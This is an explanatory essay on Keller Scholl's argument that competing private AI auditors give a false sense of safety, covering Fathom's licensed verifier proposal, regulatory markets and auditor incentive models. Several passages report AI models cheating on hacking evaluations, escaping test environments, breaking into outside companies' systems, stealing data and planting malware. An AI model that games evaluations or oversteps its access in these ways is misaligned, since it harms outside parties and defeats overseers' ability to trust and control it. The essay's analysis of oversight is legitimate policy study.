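# Keller Scholl's argument that independent AI audits give a false sense of safety

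## Scholl's essay and the proposal it answered

In an AI audit, an outside party checks an AI developer's systems, practices or claims against a stated standard. Accounting firms do something similar for the books of listed companies. A growing number of American lawmakers see audits as a way to oversee AI companies without building a large new agency, and most of their proposals would give the work to private organizations. In July 2026, Keller Scholl, an AI policy researcher, published an essay against that approach. He argued that a marketplace of AI auditors will always put speed and cost ahead of safety, so independent audits will give a false sense of safety.

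The essay ran in Transformer, a publication about the power and politics of advanced AI whose readership has grown particularly in Washington. Scholl was answering Andrew Freedman, co-founder and chief executive of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes a system of licensed "independent verification organizations", or IVOs. Fathom has a reputational stake in the idea but no obvious commercial one. According to Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, philanthropists fund the organization and it accepts no corporate donations.

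### What Freedman proposed

Freedman starts from the view that ordinary lawmaking cannot keep up with AI. In a press release from Fathom (2026), he said the technology is hard to measure and changes faster than any law can. Fathom had also argued in a June op-ed in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, that outsiders depend almost entirely on what developers choose to tell them, and that those developers are racing to justify billions in investment.

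The remedy is to split up work that a developer now does largely alone. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a version in which government sets the standards and a competitive market of licensed, expert-led organizations verifies whether AI systems meet them. Developers opt in, and those that pass earn a signal that customers and regulators can trust and "legal clarity", which in this debate usually means less exposure to lawsuits. Fathom adds on its explanatory site that a state or the federal government would authorize and oversee the market, and that the verifiers would be fully independent of industry.

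The proposal depends heavily on that last condition, because the same verifiers would be competing for the industry's business. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* also criticizes the arrangement, but makes a separate argument from Scholl's, that a developer who picks its own auditor creates a conflict of interest. It recommends mandatory liability insurance instead, so that insurers would have their own capital at stake when they assess a risk.

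Freedman made his fullest case for using a market in an August op-ed for Fortune (2026), published after Scholl's essay and written with Gillian Hadfield, the legal scholar who developed the underlying idea of "regulatory markets". They wrote that every transformative technology eventually acquires inspectors, auditors, standards bodies and insurers independent of the companies making it. Most expertise in frontier AI safety is still inside the AI companies. A market for verification would give engineers and cybersecurity researchers somewhere else to work, and over time passing verification could become as routine a mark of credibility as a clean financial audit.

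There is also a more practical reason, which Irwin (2026) sets out in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*. Most Americans working on IVOs assume that government is too bureaucratic to evaluate such fast-moving technology in time, and that politics would get in the way of staffing and funding a program of this size. They can point to the Food and Drug Administration, a public agency that approves drugs before sale and that critics often call too slow. In securities law, by contrast, private firms do the auditing under public oversight. Speed has thus been part of the case for private verifiers from the beginning, because supporters want auditors who can keep pace with the developers. Scholl argues that a market will reward keeping pace above everything else.

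### The terms of the debate

Much of the disagreement depends on what kind of check people mean by "audit", so a few definitions are needed first.

A *frontier developer* is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that builds the most capable AI models. Legislators usually single out the larger ones. The new Illinois audit requirement, for example, applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

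A *safety framework* is a developer's published account of how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. The same Illinois law requires large frontier developers to write one and post it publicly, as Senator Bryant explains to constituents in *Bryant's Bulletin* (2026). Suppose a developer's framework promises that the company will test whether each model can carry out a serious cyberattack before releasing it, and will hold back any model that scores above a certain level.

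The test in that promise is an *evaluation*, which measures what a model can do or tends to do. An audit also requires someone to compare that measurement with a standard and decide whether the model passes. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs evaluations of hacking ability. In July 2026 it reported that every frontier model it had tested tried to cheat on them, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*. An evaluation's result may also apply only to the version tested. After AISI examined OpenAI's GPT-5.5, OpenAI said that it had fixed a problem with the safeguards against misuse for hacking. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that AISI was unable to test the final configuration properly, so outsiders had to take OpenAI's word for the fix.

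A *compliance audit* checks whether a developer did what its own framework or the law requires. For the imaginary developer above, the auditor would ask for evidence that the company ran the cyberattack test on each new model before release and held back any model above the stated level. Illinois chose this kind of audit. Irwin calls it a fairly light requirement because it measures companies against their own promises.

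An *adequacy audit* examines whether the safeguards are good enough, regardless of what the developer promised. The auditor would ask whether the test is hard enough to reveal a dangerous model and whether the company set a sensible threshold for holding a model back. A developer that promised little and kept its promises could pass the first kind of audit and fail this one. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would require this kind of review for the largest developers.

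An *independent verification organization* is a private body, licensed by government, that checks whether AI developers or systems meet safety standards. The FRONTIER Act would require the very largest developers to retain one licensed by the Commerce Department. Some groups already do comparable work without such a license. METR, for instance, tests models for AI companies that invite it to do so. The federal bill's requirement would differ from Fathom's opt-in model, and this matters for Scholl's argument because a developer that disliked a strict verifier could not leave the scheme, as it can under a voluntary one, and could only look for a different verifier.

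### What the thesis commits Scholl to

Scholl's thesis combines three claims, about what auditors compete on, how strong that competition is, and what other people will come to believe. They are best considered separately because they need different evidence and are not equally plausible.

The easiest claim to accept is that auditors will compete on speed and cost. A developer with a launch date wants a quick verdict, and a buyer who sees two services as equivalent will normally choose the cheaper one. This competition need not do harm. An auditor who automates the paperwork and cuts an audit from two months to two weeks has made it better value without making it weaker. But auditors can also save time and money in ways that weaken the checking, such as running fewer tests, using less senior staff, or spending less time following up odd results. A customer who wants only the certificate may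 not care how the auditor made the savings, and outsiders may be unable to tell.

Taken literally, "always" covers every possible market of AI auditors, regardless of who pays them, the terms of their licenses, or how severely the government punishes lax ones. A single market in which auditors stayed strict would refute the claim. Freedman's model relies on licensing to keep them strict. A verifier that lost its license for being lenient would lose its whole business, which is far more than the one fee it loses when a client leaves because it was strict. That should favor strictness if the licensing authority can recognize a poor audit and is willing to act on it, but a regulator with few technical staff may fail at both.

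A weaker version of the claim, without "always", is that competition pushes auditors toward speed and low cost unless something stronger holds them back. This version is much easier to defend and more useful to a legislator, who can then ask what the stronger thing would be and whether a given bill supplies it. But unlike Scholl's own wording, it is compatible with Freedman's proposal, because a supporter of IVOs could accept it in full and reply that licensing is meant to hold auditors back.

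A bad audit gives false reassurance only if people rely on it. If everyone knew that AI auditors were cheap and hasty, their certificates would waste money but deceive nobody. But Fathom's model makes reliance likely, because it is meant to produce a signal that the public, customers and regulators will trust. The legal benefit makes undeserved approval more harmful, because it may also give the company some protection in court.

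An auditor who has done nothing wrong can also falsely reassure people. If a developer promises little and keeps its word, a careful, expensive and wholly independent compliance audit would pass it, and a newspaper reader might well conclude that its models are safe. The audit would have checked only whether the developer kept its promises, while the reader wanted to know whether the models were safe. Commercial pressure plays no part in this error, so making auditors more independent would not prevent it, although a shift from compliance to adequacy audits might.

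Scholl's thesis is also limited to a marketplace, so it gives no direct reason to distrust a government tester such as AISI, which has no clients to lose. Whether the sense of safety is false also depends on what people would believe without audits. They would have the developers' own statements, which were the source of Fathom's complaint. Even a mediocre audit could improve on those if readers treated it as mediocre. Audits would make matters worse only if they raised confidence more than they raised safety, or if they displaced better oversight that legislators would otherwise have adopted.

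### Why the question was live in July 2026

Lawmakers had been considering third-party AI audits for two years. California's SB 1047, which failed in 2024, set off an early fight over them, and the first draft of New York's RAISE Act contained an audit requirement that legislators dropped before the governor signed the bill. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which named IVOs. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* judged the IVO section the best part of the 269-page draft, so Scholl was writing for readers who had recently seen the same publication praise the idea.

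On July 6, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) identified as the first state requirement for third-party audits of large frontier developers. The audits do not begin until January 1, 2028, so neither Scholl nor Freedman could cite their results when they disagreed. Both were making predictions about a market that barely existed, and the closest evidence came from other industries.

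Two disclosures from OpenAI gave the dispute more urgency. On July 20 the company reported that a model in internal use had got around the restrictions of its test environment and published its solutions to a benchmark online, although researchers had asked for them to stay private. The next day it said that two of its models had hacked out of a controlled test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to cheat on an internal evaluation, according to Fortune's *OpenAI* (2026). Transformer reported that Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in the week before without knowing that OpenAI's models were behind it. Supporters of outside verification could cite both incidents as proof that it is needed, though a skeptic could fairly ask whether an auditor on a short contract would have found the weaknesses beforehand.

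In the same week, Obernolte and Trahan formally introduced their bill under its new name, the FRONTIER Act, and Fathom welcomed it. Transformer reported that Chris Fall resigned that week after only three months as head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models. It also reported that the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios told lawmakers the center needed more resources to recruit testers. The government's limited capacity strengthens the case for giving the work to private verifiers, but also makes it harder to believe that it could oversee them.

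## How independent verification organizations would work

Fathom's design divides the oversight of AI among a government body, licensed verifiers and the developers who hire them. *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, by Hadfield and Freedman, described this division in April 2026. The design can be illustrated with an imaginary company whose chatbot is popular with teenagers.

### From public goal to certificate

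The government first decides what result it wants. It might require that chatbots not encourage users to harm themselves, and it could state this as a maximum failure rate or as a principle for experts to interpret. Either would be an *outcome-based standard*, a rule that states the required result and leaves the method open. In *Private Governance*, a July 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Hadfield compared it to pollution control. An old-fashioned law tells a factory which scrubber to install in its smokestack, while an outcome-based law limits what the smokestack may emit. Fathom leaves this step to government because it involves deciding how much risk to accept, and voters can hold a government accountable for that decision. Taxpayers cover the cost. If officials choose a vague or unsuitable outcome, nobody can later tell whether a verifier has done its job.

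Prospective verifiers would then apply for licenses. Each would submit a plan showing that its methods are independent, credible and adequate to the risk, and the government would accept or reject it. Several IVOs would hold licenses for the same outcome. One might run thousands of simulated conversations with the chatbot, while another might have a panel of clinicians read transcripts. Applicants would need money from investors or donors to develop their methods before they had any customers, and those denied a license would have no verification service to sell.

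The chatbot company now picks an IVO. Under the main proposals, developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers, which is the feature AI Frontiers objects to. A company could also stay out of a voluntary scheme and lose only the benefits. In June 2026, however, Fathom said that participation should not be optional for catastrophic risks, and it listed cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI systems, and self-improving AI. It still prefers a voluntary system for harms to people and property, including those our chatbot might cause.

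The IVO designs and runs the tests itself. Fathom contrasts this with an audit of a company's paperwork and compares it to an independent crash test, so it means something closer to an adequacy audit than a compliance audit. If the chatbot fails, the company gets no certificate, but in a voluntary scheme it could still sell the product. A certified product that later fell below the standard would lose its certification. A compulsory scheme needs a stronger penalty. The federal draft of June 2026 would have had IVOs alert attorneys general, who could go to court.

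A company that passes gets some legal protection and a seal to show its customers. Hadfield and Freedman cite an Ohio bill that would create a "rebuttable presumption" of reasonable care. If a user were hurt and sued a verified chatbot company for negligence, the court would assume that the company had been reasonably careful unless the user had strong enough evidence to overturn that assumption. Insurers might also charge verified companies less, and large customers could refuse to buy from unverified ones. The developer pays the IVO's fee, but the legal protection it receives makes it harder for injured users to win their cases.

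The licensing body would also have to monitor the IVOs. It could revoke a license if the verifier's plan proved misleading, if the verifier lost its independence, or if technological change made its methods obsolete. This supervision would again need public money, and its failures would be hard to notice because a developer and its verifier might both be happy with an easy test.

### Where the idea came from

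*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) describes a *regulatory market* as a system in which government sets the required outcomes and licensed private regulators compete to oversee companies. Hadfield had worked on the idea for years before applying it to AI in a December 2019 preprint of the paper, written with Jack Clark, who was then policy director at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic.

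Hadfield and Clark wanted to solve two problems together. The first, which they call the technical deficit, is that governments lack the technical knowledge to write good detailed rules for AI. The usual alternative is to rely on industry standards bodies, but that creates the second problem, a democratic deficit, because engineers employed mainly by the affected companies decide questions such as what counts as unfair discrimination. The public may also be unable to read the resulting standards for free. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen AI standards from the International Organization for Standardization and had to agree not to share them.

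Hadfield and Clark's model is stricter than Fathom's voluntary tier. Companies would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, which could impose requirements on them and, with the government's authorization, collect fines. Companies could switch regulators, and would compare them on cost and efficiency. Quality is not supposed to vary, because every regulator must achieve the outcomes the government sets to keep its license. So Scholl's prediction about what auditors will compete on is fairly close to what Hadfield and Clark intend. The disagreement is about whether licensing can keep quality steady under that competition.

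Hadfield and Clark use biological weapons as an example. The government would announce a date by which every frontier developer must hire a licensed "red-teaming" company, which attacks a model to find its weaknesses. An expert group would license only companies whose testing gave high confidence that attackers could not use a model to help non-state groups make dangerous toxins. The experts would define "high confidence" and add more specific requirements as they learned more. In April 2024 the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI?* brought together 33 experts to look for practical ways to implement the general model.

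Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who was then a fellow at Fathom, proposed a voluntary version of the idea in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Government would authorize private bodies to certify developers who opt in and meet a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from tort liability (civil lawsuits over injury or damage) when customers misuse their models. If a criminal used a certified developer's model to commit fraud, for example, the victim would have a harder time suing the developer. Ball also wanted the certifiers to examine whole companies rather than individual models. Developers update their models almost weekly, so a certificate for one model could soon be out of date, whereas a company's safety practices last longer.

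Because Ball's scheme would be voluntary, certifiers would compete with one another and with the option of having no certifier, so they would have to offer something developers wanted. Ball included safeguards against a race to the bottom. He also argued that government should authorize several bodies, because nobody yet knows which approach to governing AI works best.

Fathom proposed "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", or MROs. Freedman explained in *How Fathom's Research Led Us to Propose Multistakeholder Regulatory Organizations* that a state would license MROs to develop best practices and to audit and certify AI companies against them. Fathom chose tort law as the legal basis partly because it exists in every state, so one state's definition of reasonable care can influence courts elsewhere. Tort law also covers physical injury and property damage, which Fathom considered some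 of the most significant near-term risks.

Freedman supported the proposal with polling by Fathom, which found that 65% of voters would trust a public-private coalition to develop guardrails for AI, compared with 50% for AI companies and 45% for the federal government. But the coalition in the question consisted of AI companies, scholars and policy experts, so the result is weak evidence of support for verifiers that are meant to be independent of industry.

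By mid-2025, Fathom was calling these bodies independent verification organizations. "Independent" suggests keeping industry at a distance, while the word it replaced suggested including it, and "verification" is a more modest job than "regulation". The design otherwise stayed mostly the same.

Several people behind the idea have ties to Fathom or to the industry. Hadfield's CV (2026) lists a senior advisory role at Fathom since 2025 and a part-time research post at Google, and Clark's company is one that IVOs would check. Fathom relies on philanthropists for funding and, according to its *Approach* page, accepts neither corporate money nor donations from foreign entities associated with "countries of concern."

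### California's SB 813

State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced the first bill based on the model in California in 2025. SB 813 would have let the state attorney general accredit private organizations to certify AI developers who volunteered. Freedman said on The Cognitive Revolution that each certifier would define its own area of expertise, such as chatbots or self-driving cars. It would then have to show the state repeatedly that the products it certified were causing less harm than others. A certifier that could not match its rivals' results would risk losing the right to certify.

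Freedman's account goes further than Hadfield and Clark's licensing, under which every regulator must meet the same standard. In his account, certifiers would also compete with each other on safety results, which he expected to produce a race to the top. The state would have to compare certifiers fairly even though their clients might sell very different products to very different users.

Descriptions of the bill's legal protection vary. AI Frontiers calls it a shield from tort liability. Freedman thought "liability shield" was probably too strong, and described certification as evidence in court that a developer had met its duty of care. A full shield would end many cases at the outset, while evidence of care would still let an injured person argue that the certificate was undeserved.

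Freedman liked the connection to lawsuits because developers would pay for certification only where they expected someone to sue, which would direct attention to real risks. But this would leave gaps where a harm is serious and a lawsuit seems unlikely, for example because nobody could trace the damage to a particular model. That is a good reason to make verification of catastrophic risks compulsory, as Fathom now recommends.

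Some scholars and researchers backed SB 813 in an open letter, though Freedman himself said in July 2025 that it needed quite a bit of revision. The bill never became law, but AI Frontiers reported in 2026 that similar proposals were likely to return.

### The exercise with Transluce

In mid-2025, while SB 813 was pending, Fathom held its first "tabletop" exercise, a structured role-play of the verification process. It ran the exercise with the technical team at Transluce, an AI research group that Fathom's *Partnerships* page lists as a partner. According to Fathom's *Behind the Scenes of an Independent Verification Organization (IVO)*, the participants came from machine learning, political science, tort law, philosophy, cybersecurity and mental health. They spent a full day modeling the process, then discussed how it would apply to an AI system that generates computer code with security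 vulnerabilities and to one that generates material encouraging self-harm.

The two cases need very different verifiers. A tester can count known flaws in generated code, often with an automated scan, but someone must still decide how many are acceptable, given that human programmers also write vulnerable code. Encouragement of self-harm is harder to score because a sentence that is harmless to one user may be dangerous to another, and a tester would need clinical advice to tell the difference. Fathom's mix of participants reflected these different needs. An IVO licensed to verify one outcome might not be competent to verify the other, so a general license for "AI safety" would mean very little.

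The exercise was a role-play, so it could show whether the steps fit together but not whether commercial pressure would distort them. The participants had no launch date to meet and no real client to lose, while Scholl's argument is about verifiers who face both pressures.

Fathom ran another simulation in Paris in February 2026, this time including a crisis. According to Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, organizers were still asking how IVOs would operate, how regulators, developers and verifiers would deal with one another, and what would happen when something went wrong. Speakers also pointed out that typical evaluations use a handful of prompts, although some failures emerge only after hundreds of exchanges. A quick test of our company's chatbot could easily miss the conversations that matter most. Panelists added that industry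 demand for independent assurance was still too weak and that venture capitalists were hesitant to invest. With so few customers, losing even one would be expensive for an IVO.

### Why Fathom prefers private verifiers

Fathom objects that government is slow and that an agency would know too little. Fathom's *IVOs in Action* adds that major developers often choose, or are forced, to put speed and innovation ahead of safety, so Fathom does not trust them to do the job alone either.

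Hadfield argues that the people working with a new AI system are the ones who know how it behaves, and that legislatures and courts learn from them slowly. A market would reward those people for turning what they know into better tests. Hadfield and Clark doubt that government engineers would have the same incentive to innovate, or that a public agency would risk money on several competing methods when most might fail. If several countries licensed the same private verifier, a developer could also satisfy all of them with largely the same tests, and each country could still set the outcomes it requires.

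Before Fathom, Freedman oversaw Colorado's introduction of legal cannabis. The state had not foreseen the problems that cannabis edibles would cause and had to change its rules. He concludes that AI oversight must be able to adapt. But in Colorado a government adapted, so the example supports private verifiers only when combined with his further point that AI policy is far more complicated. Even then, it does not show that a well-staffed AI agency would be unable to adapt.

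In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) name METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, cybersecurity firms and the big audit firms as organizations that already have much of the expertise needed for private verification. They think the missing piece is a system that requires and rewards independent evaluation. Hadfield and Clark accept that the government body that licenses verifiers must have enough technical staff to judge them, so a regulatory market would reduce the government's recruitment problem without removing it.

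### Who would check the verifiers

Hadfield and Clark anticipated much of Scholl's worry. They warn that private regulators trying to win business might "collaborate with those companies to cheat on government goals". As their main safeguard, the government would measure each regulator's results and suspend, restrict or revoke the licenses of those that lower their standards to attract clients. The government could audit random samples of a regulator's work, or try to break through the protections the regulator had approved.

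Proponents also want to keep the market competitive. Government could cap each regulator's market share, make it easier for developers to switch regulators, and use antitrust law against collusion. Regulators would have a reason to expose a rival that was winning customers by being lenient. But easier switching also helps a developer leave a strict regulator, so it protects the public only if the licensing body notices where the developer goes and why.

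Measuring results works best for harms that happen often. A government can count self-driving car crashes and compare the clients of different regulators. It cannot do that for AI-assisted biological attacks, because there might be none for years under either a lax regulator or an excellent one. In their bioweapons example, Hadfield and Clark have an expert group judge the regulators' methods. That may be the best available check, but it is much weaker than a record of outcomes, and it applies to the risks that Fathom considers most serious.

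The small number of frontier developers is another difficulty. Hadfield and Clark say that government might have to supervise only five or ten regulators instead of, say, 1,000 AI companies. With only a handful of frontier developers, government would not have fewer organizations to supervise. Hadfield and Clark also acknowledge that two or three companies could not easily support a competitive market of regulators, and Fathom concedes that a competitive marketplace suits its voluntary tier better than its compulsory one.

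All these safeguards depend on a government willing to pay for oversight and use its powers. Hadfield and Clark say that their model cannot make up for a lack of political will.

In July 2026, the month Scholl's essay appeared, Fathom said the verifiers would also need rules on conflicts of interest, common standards for what a complete evaluation includes, and accreditation for both firms and individuals. Much of this is copied from financial auditing, whose standards, licensing and oversight developed over decades, often after scandals. Fathom acknowledges that AI has no equivalent yet. Many evaluators have commercial relationships with companies whose systems they might evaluate, and Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an evaluation company, told Fathom that being purely independent is "nearly impossible" at present.

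Chowdhury also said that she always works with the client to define a good result, because clear standards do not exist. Under Fathom's model, government would define it instead. Until a government produces usable standards, an IVO's customer would probably keep some influence over the test it pays for.

Fathom also wants the law to settle who is liable when a system passes an evaluation and later causes harm. Open-ended liability discourages evaluators from entering the field, and Chowdhury would like legislation to give them some protection. Fathom says this protection should not excuse shoddy work. Its details will matter because fear of a lawsuit is one of the few reasons evaluators would have to be strict even if the licensing body were not paying attention.

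## Why competing auditors may favor speed and low cost

An auditor may become lenient just by selling the service its customers prefer, without taking bribes or lying. The developer pays the audit fee and loses income for every week a launch is delayed, but a danger the audit misses may mostly hurt other people. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, a comparison of auditing in nine industries, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues warn that AI developers could severely harm third parties who never agreed to the risk.

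Auditors want to win the current contract and be hired again. Stein and colleagues describe auditors chosen by the company they audit as "lenient for re-selection", whereas auditors appointed by a public body have to show quality to be reappointed. They draw this idealized pattern from earlier research on auditing and did not measure it in AI, but the conditions for it exist there. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) reports that third-party assessments of AI systems still rely on vendors that the company selects. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* adds that many of these assessors are small and could easily become financially dependent on the companies they evaluate.

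### The developer's choice

A hypothetical example shows how strong the incentive could be. Suppose a thorough audit costs $3 million and takes 12 weeks, a quick one costs $1 million and takes 3 weeks, and each week of delay costs the developer $5 million. Including the delay, the thorough audit costs $63 million and the quick one $16 million, so the developer will choose the thorough audit only if it is worth at least $47 million more.

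Delay accounts for $45 million of that difference and the fee for only $2 million, so a developer would choose the quick audit even if the thorough one were free. If frontier developers lose close to this much by waiting, auditors will compete far more on speed than on price.

The thorough audit might still be better for society as a whole. Suppose it is two percentage points more likely to prevent an accident that would cause $10 billion of damage. The extra safety is then worth $200 million to society. But if the developer expects to pay for only a tenth of the damage, through lawsuits and lost customers, the extra safety is worth just $20 million to the company. The developer would have to bear almost a quarter of the damage before the thorough audit made commercial sense. Legal protection for verified developers would reduce the share they bear, making a careful audit less valuable to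 them.

Competition on speed could also do some good. Suppose an auditor ran the same 12 weeks of tests alongside the developer's own work and delayed the launch by only 3 weeks. The thorough audit would then cost $18 million in total, only $2 million more than the quick one. Developers would pay well for that, which would give auditors a reason to find faster ways to test thoroughly. Hadfield and Clark want this kind of innovation from a regulatory market. But auditors could also save time by dropping half the tests, which is much easier.

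### When leniency pays the auditor

An auditor that cares only about money will be lenient unless the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the resulting loss, exceeds the gain. Suppose leniency would earn it an extra $2 million, but getting caught would cost it its license and $40 million in future profits. It will then be strict only if the chance of getting caught is above 5%.

An auditor gets caught only if the missed danger causes a visible failure, someone traces the failure to a poor audit, and the licensing body revokes the license. If the chances of these are 20%, 50% and 50%, the overall chance is 5%. It could be much lower for a danger that rarely materializes. The government could improve the odds without waiting for an accident by checking a sample of audits itself, as Hadfield and Clark suggest. If it re-examined one audit in ten and recognized a poor one 60% of the time,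 that alone would give a 6% chance of catching the auditor.

The threshold also depends on the size of the client and the value of the license. If leniency let an auditor keep a large developer's business, worth $10 million over several years, the chance of getting caught would have to exceed 25%. It would also have to exceed 25% for the original $2 million gain if the auditor were a new firm with a license worth only $8 million.

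The incentive argument therefore does not support the word "always" in Scholl's thesis. In the $40 million example, an auditor with a 4% chance of getting caught would be lenient, but the same auditor with the same clients and rivals would be strict if the chance were 6%. If every licensed auditor were strict, none would sell the quick audit, so no developer could save the $47 million by switching. To defend "always", Scholl would have to show that no government could raise the chance of detection above the threshold, and the motives of auditors and developers cannot establish that.

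### A model of the market

In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) modeled Hadfield and Clark's regulatory market using evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy more successful peers and occasionally try something new. They used the model to calculate how such a market would behave in the long run.

The model has 50 auditors, 50 AI companies and a government that sets the auditors' incentives. The companies are racing to be first with a valuable new AI capability. A company that neglects safety moves faster but risks a disaster that would wipe out its winnings. Each auditor decides whether to invest in good tools and staff. In the main results, a good auditor catches an unsafe company 60% of the time and slows it to half the speed of a safe one, while a poor auditor never catches any. Companies see how good their auditor is before they choose whether to always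 be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only when the auditor is good.

Bova and colleagues assume that a good auditor loses one unit of money on each company it audits, while a poor one breaks even. This is close to Scholl's premise that the market by itself does not reward careful work. They ask whether a government could correct this even if it cannot tell good auditors from poor ones in advance.

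One possibility is a "bounty", which pays auditors only when they catch an unsafe company. The other is a "vigilant" incentive, which pays every auditor but takes the money back from any that misses unsafe behavior. With a payment of 1.2 units per company, the model's formulas give these earnings:

| How companies behave | Bounty: good auditor | Bounty: poor auditor | Vigilant: good auditor | Vigilant: poor auditor |
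|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the auditor is good | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

Bounties can discourage auditors from investing in quality, even though they sound efficient because the government pays only for results. A good auditor deters companies from behaving unsafely, so it catches nobody and earns no bounty to cover its expensive tools. It then stops investing, and the companies return to unsafe behavior. In the long run, no auditor in the model invests in quality, and companies behave as they would with no auditors at all. Bova and colleagues say that such auditors would "only give us a false impression of safety". This is very close to Scholl's conclusion, although companies in the model do not seek out lenient auditors.

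Vigilant incentives work much better. When companies behave safely in front of a good auditor but not a poor one, only the good auditor keeps its payment. If that payment exceeds the one-unit cost of being good, many auditors invest in quality, but not all. Once companies are safe all the time, a poor auditor earns 1.2 units without that investment, while a good one earns 0.2. Some auditors then become complacent, and unsafe behavior can return.

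This result depends on the government noticing whenever a poor auditor misses something. If it noticed only half the time, a poor auditor would keep 0.6 units on average and do better than a good one, so the government would have to raise the payment above 2 units to make quality worthwhile. If it noticed 5% of the time, the payment would have to exceed 20 units, just as the possible loss in the license example had to be 20 times the gain when the chance of detection was 5%. Bova and colleagues accept that their scheme needs a government that understands cutting-edge AI and can monitor companies independently.

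The journal version, Bova (2024), also titled *Both eyes open*, calls bounties "adversarial incentives" and tests several variations. Giving a fifth of the money as bounties was enough to make the vigilant scheme collapse. A large penalty for auditors that failed to prevent a disaster drove out nearly all poor auditing, except where the risks were very low. But if good auditors also faced a high risk of the penalty, there would probably be no auditors.

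Another variation, with only around ten AI companies, is more worrying for frontier AI. Vigilant incentives became less effective because the companies behaved more erratically. Bova and co-authors conclude that auditing might then no longer be enough to protect society from large companies' systems. Having only about ten auditors made no difference, but the model leaves out competition between auditors. The researchers expect including it would mean even fewer good auditors in a market with only a few firms.

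The paper also compares private auditors with a government regulator that is equally good at catching unsafe companies. The regulator deters more unsafe behavior, but it also slows companies down when the risks are low enough that speed would be better. The paper therefore favors the private market when the level of risk is uncertain. But its basic model measures what is good for society by adding up the companies' own payoffs, so it ignores harm to anyone else. When the paper adds large harms to the public, slowing companies too much is no longer an important concern, which weakens its main reason for preferring private auditors.

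The model cannot test Scholl's claim directly, because it assigns each company an auditor instead of letting companies choose. It also leaves out collusion. Outside the model, the researchers do expect developers to pay more to auditors they think will judge them favorably. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), a later study that used language models as the players in a similar game, still listed competition between regulators as future work. The 2023 and 2024 papers do show that quality can collapse or survive in the same market, depending on how the government rewards auditors. Their figures, including 60% and 1.2, are assumptions chosen to explore the idea, not targets for a real law.

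### What competition could do for quality

Supporters of private verification think competition can discipline auditors as well as tempt them. AI Frontiers, although critical of IVOs, summarizes their view as the belief that competition keeps private verifiers' standards high.

The first is reputation. An auditor known for strictness sells a more valuable certificate, and if an auditor approves a dangerous model, its certificates may become worthless. Bova and co-authors acknowledge that this could undermine their assumption that good auditing loses money. Developers might pay extra for a prestigious auditor, and a company might struggle to win users' trust if a rival could show that it had been evaluated more reliably. In the earlier example, a developer would choose the thorough audit if the more respected certificate brought in $50 million in extra business.

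For that to work, failures have to become visible, and in August 2026 Freedman and Hadfield gave a good reason to doubt that they would. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, Anthropic checked its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. A contractor had accidentally connected a testing environment to the internet. The models stole data in one case and planted malware in another, and nobody detected it at the time. Freedman and Hadfield point out that the public knows about these incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them.

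They used the incidents to argue for independent verification, and their argument is strong. But the same secrecy would protect a bad verifier. If Anthropic had hired a careless auditor before the break-ins, the auditor would have kept its good reputation for months, and perhaps permanently if Anthropic had said nothing. Reputation therefore cannot replace rules on reporting incidents, because it depends on the information those rules would produce.

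Even a spotless record is hard to interpret, because a strict auditor and a lax one may both go years without a client causing a disaster, particularly if the clients are careful anyway. Bova and co-authors warn that rating auditors by how many problems they find could act as a hidden bounty. It would punish auditors whose clients had become safer and might tempt others to exaggerate. Fathom describes the field of independent evaluation as growing but still young, so few evaluators can have a long record to judge.

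The buyers also have to want rigor, because developers are the auditors' customers and an auditor can build a reputation among them for being quick and undemanding. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), which adds users to a similar game between AI companies and regulators, concludes that discerning users are vital to effective regulation. Most chatbot users could not judge an audit of a chatbot's ability to help with a cyberattack, so the discerning buyers would probably have to be organizations with money at risk.

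Insurers are the most promising candidates to demand audits. In Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute calls for independent safety audits* (2026), Miles Brundage, who founded the auditing nonprofit AVERI, says he has had many conversations with insurers. They could require an audit before covering AI developers or large companies that rely on AI. One specialist insurer, the AI Underwriting Company, has donated to AVERI. Brundage also thinks investors may demand audits before putting millions or billions of dollars into AI companies.

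An insurer that relied on a lax audit could lose its own money, so it has a much better reason than a developer to check the auditor. But its interest in rigor extends only to the losses it covers. An insurer whose policy compensates a business when its AI system stops working has little reason to ask whether the same system could help someone make a biological weapon. Good auditors may also need insurers to create demand for their work, but Freedman and Hadfield say that frontier AI is difficult to insure today because insurers have no trusted third-party assessments to rely on.

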